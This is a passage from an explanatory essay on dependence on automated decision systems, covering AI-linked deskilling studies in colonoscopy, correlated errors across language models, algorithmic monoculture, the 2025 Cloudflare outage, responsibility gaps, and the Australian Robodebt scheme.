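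Bainbridge also warned that the first years of automation can give a false impression. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her time, which were "riding on their skills", and the next generation would not have those skills. Similarly, if an insurer's assessors decided cases by hand this year instead of using its system's output, they might do well because they learned the job ten years ago.

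### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off.

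The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the data were compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

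This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find. The patients also differed between the periods, and adjusting for age and sex may not have removed every difference.

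Another figure in the study supports the critics. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. If the AI helped as much as it had in earlier trials, that rate should have gone up. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

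Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without it. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging 27 years' experience could truly lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps, and someone who gets used to waiting for a marker may keep waiting when the AI is off.

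#### Later colonoscopy studies

When Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, she found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

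| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after working with the AI than before. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' data are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

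Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any effect of using AI may therefore wear off once doctors stop using it, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. If so, doctors' performance could recover during a month-long AI outage, but might not if the AI were off only every other day.

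*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. But doctors can improve in three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, perhaps because the AI drew their attention to tiny growths. If so, a hospital's overall detection rate could stay steady while its doctors got worse at finding the most serious growths.

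So far, one study has found a worrying decline, but the result has several rival explanations, and two later studies found no decline. None of the three randomly assigned some doctors to work with AI for months and others to work without it.

### Skills that people never learn

A trainee who joins the insurer next year starts without the skill of pricing by hand, and she may approve thousands of proposals without ever pricing a kitchen herself.

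*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two trials with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, those given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

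How people used the AI may explain the difference. In both trials, those who asked it for explanations tended to learn, while those who had it do the work tended not to. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86.

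A manager can't easily tell which trainees are learning. In the puzzle study, people's scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes a similar point about 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even though only one has become more skilled. Users whose practice records showed a stronger pattern associated with AI improved more slowly, but this link appeared only among users unconnected to the teams for two elite contests. Those contests forbid AI, so they probably select people who used it to learn.

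The insurer could do the same by having each trainee work through twenty old claims without the system. If it waits until the system breaks down to find out what they can do, the people who could have taught them may have already left.

### Teams that no longer exist

An organisation can lose an ability when staff leave, even if they have forgotten nothing. In the 2000s the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s, to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind. Engineers eventually found that the original material had depended on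 an impurity whose importance its first makers had not recognised.

An insurer could suffer a similar loss after automating its claims, although computers didn't cause this one. Suppose it moves its ten assessors to sales. Each can still price a kitchen, but the list of builders' rates is two years old, nobody shares out the files and none of them has authority to sign a payment. A test of whether anyone can do the work would not reveal that the insurer couldn't start this week.

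### Calculators and compilers

People have handed skills over to machines before without harm. Few accountants can work out a square root on paper, and few programmers could write the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Anyone who worries that assessors will forget how to price kitchens should probably explain why this skill is different.

Relying on calculators is less risky because they are almost always right, a broken one is easy to replace, and anyone can check a square root by multiplying the answer by itself. It also helps that different machines seldom make the same mistake. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed errors in his calculations and traced them to Intel's new Pentium chip. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Nicely could find the fault without doing long division by running the same calculation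 on computers with other chips.

Compilers have many more faults than calculators, and programmers find them in much the same way. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the results. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and had never seen a majority of the compilers produce the same wrong answer.

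So the objection is right that people can lose a skill without becoming dependent on a system. The insurer has no reason to keep people who can do long multiplication. But it can't assume the same about people who can price kitchens. There is often no quick way to confirm that a stain came from a slow leak, and a second claims system may be less independent of the first than one compiler is of another.

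### When two checks miss the same errors

Systems have correlated errors if they tend to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose two checks each miss a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. For an insurer whose system makes 240 errors a year, that means about 15 undetected errors instead of about 2.

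| Correlation | Errors both checks miss | Wrong letters a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 15.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 24 |

With only one check, 24 wrong letters would go out. A second check whose errors are unrelated to the first's would catch nine out of ten of those. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second catches fewer than four out of ten, although it is just as accurate on its own. People who see two checks agree may not take this correlation into account.

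#### Programs written to the same specification

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 people each write a program from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people. The study ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if a policy has a badly worded exclusion, a second system or person could easily misread it in the same way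 as the first.

Combining the programs still prevented many failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, but groups of three using a majority vote failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the groups never failed.

The gain was smaller in a study of simpler programming problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. They would have expected roughly 95% if the programs had failed independently, so voting produced 44% of the expected gain. When all the programs came from one model, it produced less than 30%.

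#### Questions with the same wrong answers

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. An insurer that buys the two most accurate systems may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

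*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which partly explains its lower score, but if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

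A high correlation between models' errors can look worse than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasting errors overlap partly because forecasters are predicting the same events. If two people sensibly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will be off by the same amount on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake.

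None of these studies tested claims systems, so the insurer can't use their correlations in the formula. They do mean it shouldn't assume the correlation is zero just because the invoices come from two suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting suppliers can overstate how varied a group of models is, and recommends comparing how the models behave.

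### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when all decisions of a certain kind, such as which applicants to hire, come from the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm but leave firms worse off overall than independent, less accurate judgements would.

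Suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, and an algorithm is slightly more accurate than either firm's recruiters. Each firm does better by switching to it. But once both have switched, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's next choice. If the algorithm has underrated someone, neither firm will notice. The second firm's own recruiters would have judged the applicants independently, and that can be worth more than the small gain in accuracy.

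Raghavan now thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the common objection that when firms share an algorithm, someone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, this can't leave more people without work. With three applicants and two jobs, one person will miss out whichever algorithms the firms use. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in ninety.

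Their reply works less well for insurance, because an insurer can cover everyone who meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm shuts more people out when each firm applies a fixed threshold. If five insurers each refuse 10% of homes and their decisions are unrelated, all five refuse only one home in 100,000. If they share a system, all five refuse one in ten. Some of those homes really are too risky, and with unrelated decisions their owners would nearly always find an insurer that accepted them by mistake. But if the shared system refused a family with a sound house because of an odd survey, none of the five would insure them.

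Using different language models may not prevent shared failures. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, though some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job.

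Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a monoculture wastes information. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The votes on code and Colombian law suggest that combining language models would help, but much less than one would hope from the number of models.

Monoculture might also affect a family's appeal against an insurer's refusal. If the ombudsman's staff consult the same model as the insurer, they may repeat the insurer's mistake.

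### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Rival systems can also stop working at the same time. On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X and many other sites. The sites all used Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise bots. The file was then larger than the software allowed, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

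Someone who paid for Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both because both services went through Cloudflare, even though different companies had trained the models. People could still use services that did not go through Cloudflare, such as Google's Gemini, or a model they had downloaded to their own computer. Those who knew how could also do the work themselves.

Website owners also had the option of routing their traffic around Cloudflare. But many of them had to log in to Cloudflare's control panel to do this, and the login page relied on another Cloudflare tool that had stopped working. Owners who were already logged in could make the change, but the others couldn't use this fallback when they needed it.

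A three-hour outage would hardly matter to the insurer, because its ten assessors would fall behind by fewer than 200 claims and could catch up within days. A hospital that used the same model to read emergency scans would need another way to read them within minutes.

### Practising without the system

An insurer could find out how dependent it is on its claims system by turning the system off for a day. It would learn how many claims the assessors can decide by hand and how often they are right. It might also learn that the policy wordings are stored inside the system, or that only two people remember how to authorise a payment. If the date is announced a month in advance, the department will look more capable than it is, because people will prepare and managers will put their best assessors on duty.

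One day of testing shows little about whether skills are fading. Di Santi and Florida propose repeating "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between them. If assessors are right on 90% of claims in January and 84% in July, their accuracy is falling by one percentage point a month. The researchers have so far tried their measures only in a simulation. Real tests would have to be large, because with 50 claims in each, a six-point fall could easily be chance. To detect a fall of that size reliably, the insurer would need about 500 claims in each test, so it would have to pool the results of all ten assessors.

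The insurer should test a backup on claims that the main system got wrong to find out whether both fail on the same cases. Suppose a second supplier's system is wrong on 2% of claims overall. If its errors are unrelated to the main system's, it should get about one wrong out of 50 claims that the main system got wrong. If it gets 30 wrong, the insurer can use it during outages but not as an independent check on the main system.

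In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It had stopped teaching this in the 1990s. A sextant is much less accurate than GPS, but it is good enough to cross an ocean, and jamming satellite signals doesn't affect it. Clouds can hide the stars, but they don't stop GPS from working, so the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

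Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She admitted that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Operators at one plant got manual practice on their own, by switching the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there.

The assessors could each decide ten randomly chosen claims a month before seeing the system's proposals. At 30 to 60 minutes a claim, this would take each assessor five to ten hours, or 3% to 6% of their working time. It would also give the insurer 100 independently decided claims a month, which it needs anyway to keep its record of the system's errors up to date. Nobody has established that ten claims are enough to maintain the skill. The Polish doctors were examining hundreds of patients without AI when their detection rate fell,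 so if AI was the cause, regular practice did not prevent the fall.

Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little experience of taking over. An insurer whose system hasn't failed for three years will probably see those five to ten hours as the easiest cost to cut.

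## Who is accountable when nobody could have redone the work

An insurer that cuts its assessors' practice time may save money for years before its system wrongly refuses a family's claim for a kitchen damaged by a burst pipe. The family will want someone to explain the refusal and pay for the repairs. They may also want someone to admit fault and make sure their neighbours' claims aren't wrongly refused too. Different people can be responsible for each of these tasks.

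### Explanation, blame, liability and repair

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain what it did and to bear consequences for it. The word covers four things, and some can apply without the others. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to people who have a right to ask about it. Blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves resentment or punishment. Legal liability means that a court can make a party pay or punish it. A duty to repair is a duty to put the harm right and prevent more of it.

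Suppose an engineer at the supplier releases an update without running the usual tests, and the system stops reading handwritten notes, including the plumber's note about the family's pipe. The assessor has to answer for the refusal because she signed it, though she has never heard of the update. Most of the blame belongs to the engineer, or to a manager who told him to skip the tests. If the note was still in the file and the assessor had time to read it, she shares some of the blame. The insurer is probably liable, because the family's contract is with the insurer. The supplier has to fix the software, and the insurer has to find every other family it has wrongly refused since the update.

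Liability doesn't require blame. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even if it chose, trained and supervised him well. So someone may still have to pay for a system's error even if nobody deserves blame for it.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the usual conditions for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. Normally, he wrote, the maker transfers control of a machine to the user through its operating manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour after the sale.

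One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. The lift had to learn by trial and error, so some errors were unavoidable.

The argument applies to opaque systems generally if it runs like this:

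1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The user of an opaque system has neither control over its errors nor knowledge of them.
3. The people who made the system don't have these either.
4. There is nobody else to blame, and blaming the system itself makes no sense.
5. So when an opaque system makes a harmful error, nobody is to blame.

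#### Knowing the rate but not the case

The first premise is too generous to careless people. A driver reading a message doesn't know that a child has stepped into the road, but people blame him because he should have been looking. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that the person knew the relevant facts or should have known them.

People can also be accountable for errors when they know how many to expect but not where they are. A bottler who knows that twenty of this month's 1,000 bottles contain broken glass can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which twenty. The same goes for the assessor who knows that twenty of her letters are wrong, unless the alternatives are worse. If people working by hand would get forty letters wrong, using the system may be the responsible choice.

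Statistics can help to settle who is responsible for a system's errors. Someone who knows the error rate can decide whether to accept it, and people can deserve blame for accepting a risk they should have refused. Matthias disagrees in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

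#### What the user and the makers control

The second premise is true of only some of the assessor's mistakes. She couldn't have known about a plumber's note that never reached the file, but she could have read one on the first page. Most cases are in between. She could have caught the error in this family's claim, but perhaps only by neglecting someone else's.

Matthias objects to the suggestion that a human expert should verify every result and take responsibility for it. He discusses a system that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Nobody would need the system, he argues, if every machine came with an expert. His objection is less convincing for insurance, where an assessor can usefully check a few hundred claims out of 1,000. But he is right that printing her name on all 1,000 doesn't give her control over them.

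Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can explain and correct it, but one who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. A supplier can avoid this last stage by freezing its model before release, so that customers use the version it tested. The supplier still can't predict every output, but it controls which cases it tests, what it tells customers about the failures and whether it releases the system. The engineer who released the update could have run the tests, even though he couldn't have known about this family's pipe.

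The third premise is therefore true of particular errors, but much less often true of the risk of errors.

#### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but people still blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, people can blame a system's error on someone who bought the system without testing it or ignored the test results. Matthias partly accepts this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

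Tracing blame to an earlier choice works only if that choice was bad given what people could have known at the time. Suppose the supplier tested its system on thousands of pipes and published the failures, and the insurer audited it every month. Then a new kind of plastic pipe splits in a way no one has seen, and the system classifies it as a slow leak, so the insurer refuses the claim. Neither company made a bad choice earlier. If the assessor also had no reason to doubt the result, we can't trace the blame for the first such refusal to anyone. We probably can for the fiftieth, since somebody should have noticed the problem by then.

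#### No gap, or several

The first refusal doesn't obviously leave a gap. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. A simpler reply uses one of Matthias's own examples. If a NASA technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame. Society bears the cost of such accidents, for instance through taxes and insurance. The new pipe looks like another accident of this kind. People wouldn't blame a careful surveyor who misjudged it, so it is hard to see why they should need someone to blame when a carefully tested system does the same.

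This reply seems right about blame, but the family may still have a complaint. Some philosophers therefore distinguish four responsibility gaps with different causes. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can't explain to those affected what happened. A public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain it to citizens. An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it.

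The new pipe creates a culpability gap, which the insurer can tolerate if it pays the family. But if the assessor can't explain why the system suspected a slow leak, the family doesn't know what evidence would change the decision, and the next family will have the same problem even if this one is paid. And if nobody at the insurer thinks it is their job to look out for new kinds of pipe, the insurer will keep refusing claims like this one.

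### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people can also blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for one critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Newspapers blamed human error. The official inquiry described systemic problems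 but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

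Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as software. It counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be found to have failed.

She doesn't claim that the operators or pilots made no mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often people get more blame than they deserve. Operators don't always get more blame than they deserve. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display wrongly indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the harm came to light slowly and investigators had found the software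 error before the story became widely known.

The technicians also had no way of knowing about the fault, except from patients who reported pain. The assessor is easier to blame, because she could have opened any particular file, and after a mistake it is easy to say that she should have opened that one. The British Post Office went much further when it prosecuted branch managers over losses that existed only in its Horizon accounting software.

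#### Responsibility without authority

In the 1980s, David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, described how automation can take over the authority to decide while a person remains responsible for the outcome. Elish gives an example from 2015, when Tesla proposed that its cars would choose when to change lanes but drivers would approve each change by clicking the indicator. The click would make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned.

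The assessor has full formal authority to overrule her system, but she has less in practice if overriding takes more work than approving and may cost her part of her bonus. If the insurer also requires her to process 1,000 claims a month, it determines how many files she has time to read.

The assessor could agree to take responsibility anyway. Koskinen discusses the idea that a person and an opaque system might form one "extended agent", with the person taking responsibility for the whole, but thinks it conflicts with how trust between scientists is supposed to work. In practice, the family would know whom to be angry with, but the assessor wouldn't have any more time or information.

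### Many hands and small harms

It is more common for several people to do something slightly wrong than for nobody to do anything wrong, which is the case described in the responsibility-gap argument. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to ask what each official had done and could have done differently, rather than blame whoever was at the top or everyone equally.

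Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She argued that the number of programmers and executives involved with the Therac-25 obscured the responsibility of key individuals. As Elish recounts, she also named three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

This problem is worse when one supplier has many customers. Suppose fifty insurers use the same claims system, and each has ten assessors and handles 10,000 claims a month. A fault makes the system underpay one claim in 1,000 by £300.

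| | Underpaid families a month | Loss a month | Complaints a month, if 5% of families complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 1 | £300 | One every 20 months |
| One insurer | 10 | £3,000 | One every two months |
| All fifty insurers | 500 | £150,000 | 25 |

Over a year, 6,000 families lose £1.8 million, but hardly any would hire a lawyer over £300. An assessor who hears one such complaint every 20 months will reasonably treat it as a one-off. Only the supplier could see that there are 25 complaints a month, and it won't if insurers settle them without passing them on. Everyone who signed a letter might then have a decent excuse, and the supplier can truthfully say that nobody told it about the complaints.

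The excuses are weaker if someone could easily have combined the evidence. An insurer can require its supplier to collect corrected decisions from all the supplier's customers and report any pattern. If neither company arranges this, both deserve some blame, even though no single underpayment would have seemed worth investigating.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of whether opacity is the main reason accountability fails, because anyone could redo its calculation. From 2015 to 2019, the government used simple arithmetic to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in welfare benefits.

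Australian law based a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office often knew only her earnings for the year, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. She earned $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so averaging gives $1,000 for each.

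Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. She was entitled to the full $600 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. Averaging assigns her $1,000 of income she didn't earn in each of those fortnights, which cuts her calculated entitlement to $200. She owes nothing, but averaging creates a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, or $5,720 with the 10% penalty the scheme could add.

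The sum gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

#### Why the sum survived for four years

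The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when they needed to. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. If people didn't explain a mismatch, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

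People who received debt notices had to prove the government wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Letters went to old addresses, and officials deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated, so even people who could easily have done the arithmetic didn't know what to calculate.

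People inside government knew about the legal risk. Lawyers at the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

After a public outcry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials gave him misleading explanations, and he reported that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so anyone who relied on their assurance was ultimately relying on what the departments had told him.

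Tribunal members did redo the reasoning, and several cancelled debts because an average can't prove what a person earned in a given fortnight. The department avoided answering for the method by correcting only the debts that people challenged, while it kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

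The government's top legal adviser rejected averaging in September 2019, and in November ministers stopped using it as the sole basis for debts. In 2020 the government announced that it would repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts.

#### Who paid and who took the blame

The Australian state was legally liable and had a duty to repair the harm, so taxpayers paid. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government paid $112 million and accepted declarations that some of its decisions were invalid (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The claimants' lawyers later appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with a further $475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The scheme's designers had expected it to save money,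 but it has cost more than $2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026).

Blame has been much harder to assign. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both retired officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

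The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. His situation was like the assessor's. The proposal was one of 51 in his department's budget submission, and a checklist indicated that it needed no legislation, although he had signed a document a few weeks earlier suggesting that it did. The commission accepted that he relied on the checklist and on a brief from the finance department, and thought that a minister working at that pace was unlikely to have noticed a conflict that he needed to ask about. It added that ministers are ultimately responsible for such proposals, but not necessarily because of any personal failing.

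Many people will find this too lenient. In approving the 2021 settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". If people can deserve blame for what they should have known, far more than two may deserve it. The anti-corruption commission was looking only for corrupt conduct, not carelessness, but it agreed that there had been serious maladministration.

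#### If the system had been opaque

Robodebt shows that accountability can fail for years even when the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The people running the scheme hid the method, reversed the burden of proof and ignored the rulings against them, and an insurer using equally simple arithmetic could do the same.

But the simplicity of the sum eventually helped, because tribunal members, academics and judges could see that averaging was wrong in principle without testing thousands of cases. Once the government conceded, it could find and cancel every debt that rested on averaging. If the debts had come from an opaque model with a 2% error rate, a tribunal could have corrected one debt without learning anything about the others, and officials would have had to rework the cases to find the other victims.

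The same difference affects the remedies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, and that departments should explain the process in plain language and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing Robodebt's rule would have quickly exposed the mistake. The audit is the more important proposal for opaque systems such as language models, because publishing the billions of numbers inside a model would reveal very little by itself. Experts would need to test the model and see its record of errors.

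### When it is fair to hold a person answerable

The assessor can answer for a decision even if she couldn't have redone it. Someone who relies on a sealed box that has given correct results for 3,000 copper pipes can tell a family what the box found, how often it has been right and what evidence would change her mind. But she can't do this if the supplier keeps the record secret, or if nobody has told her that the box has never been tried on a plastic pipe. She needs to see the evidence in the file and know where the system tends to fail.

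She must also be able to act on what she finds. Suppose she can read the plumber's note but can't hold back the letter without losing pay. She can then explain the refusal truthfully, but it would be unfair to treat it as her free decision. Because she will see only one or two cases of a wider fault, she also needs to be able to report them to someone who can suspend the system or have the other files checked.

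The manager who chose 1,000 claims a month had more control over the number of errors than the assessor did. She probably had little say in the workload, and if she resigned, someone else would sign the same letters. She does bear some responsibility because, as an insurer might point out, she took the job knowing what it involved. An assessor who notices a serious fault and says nothing for a year also deserves blame.

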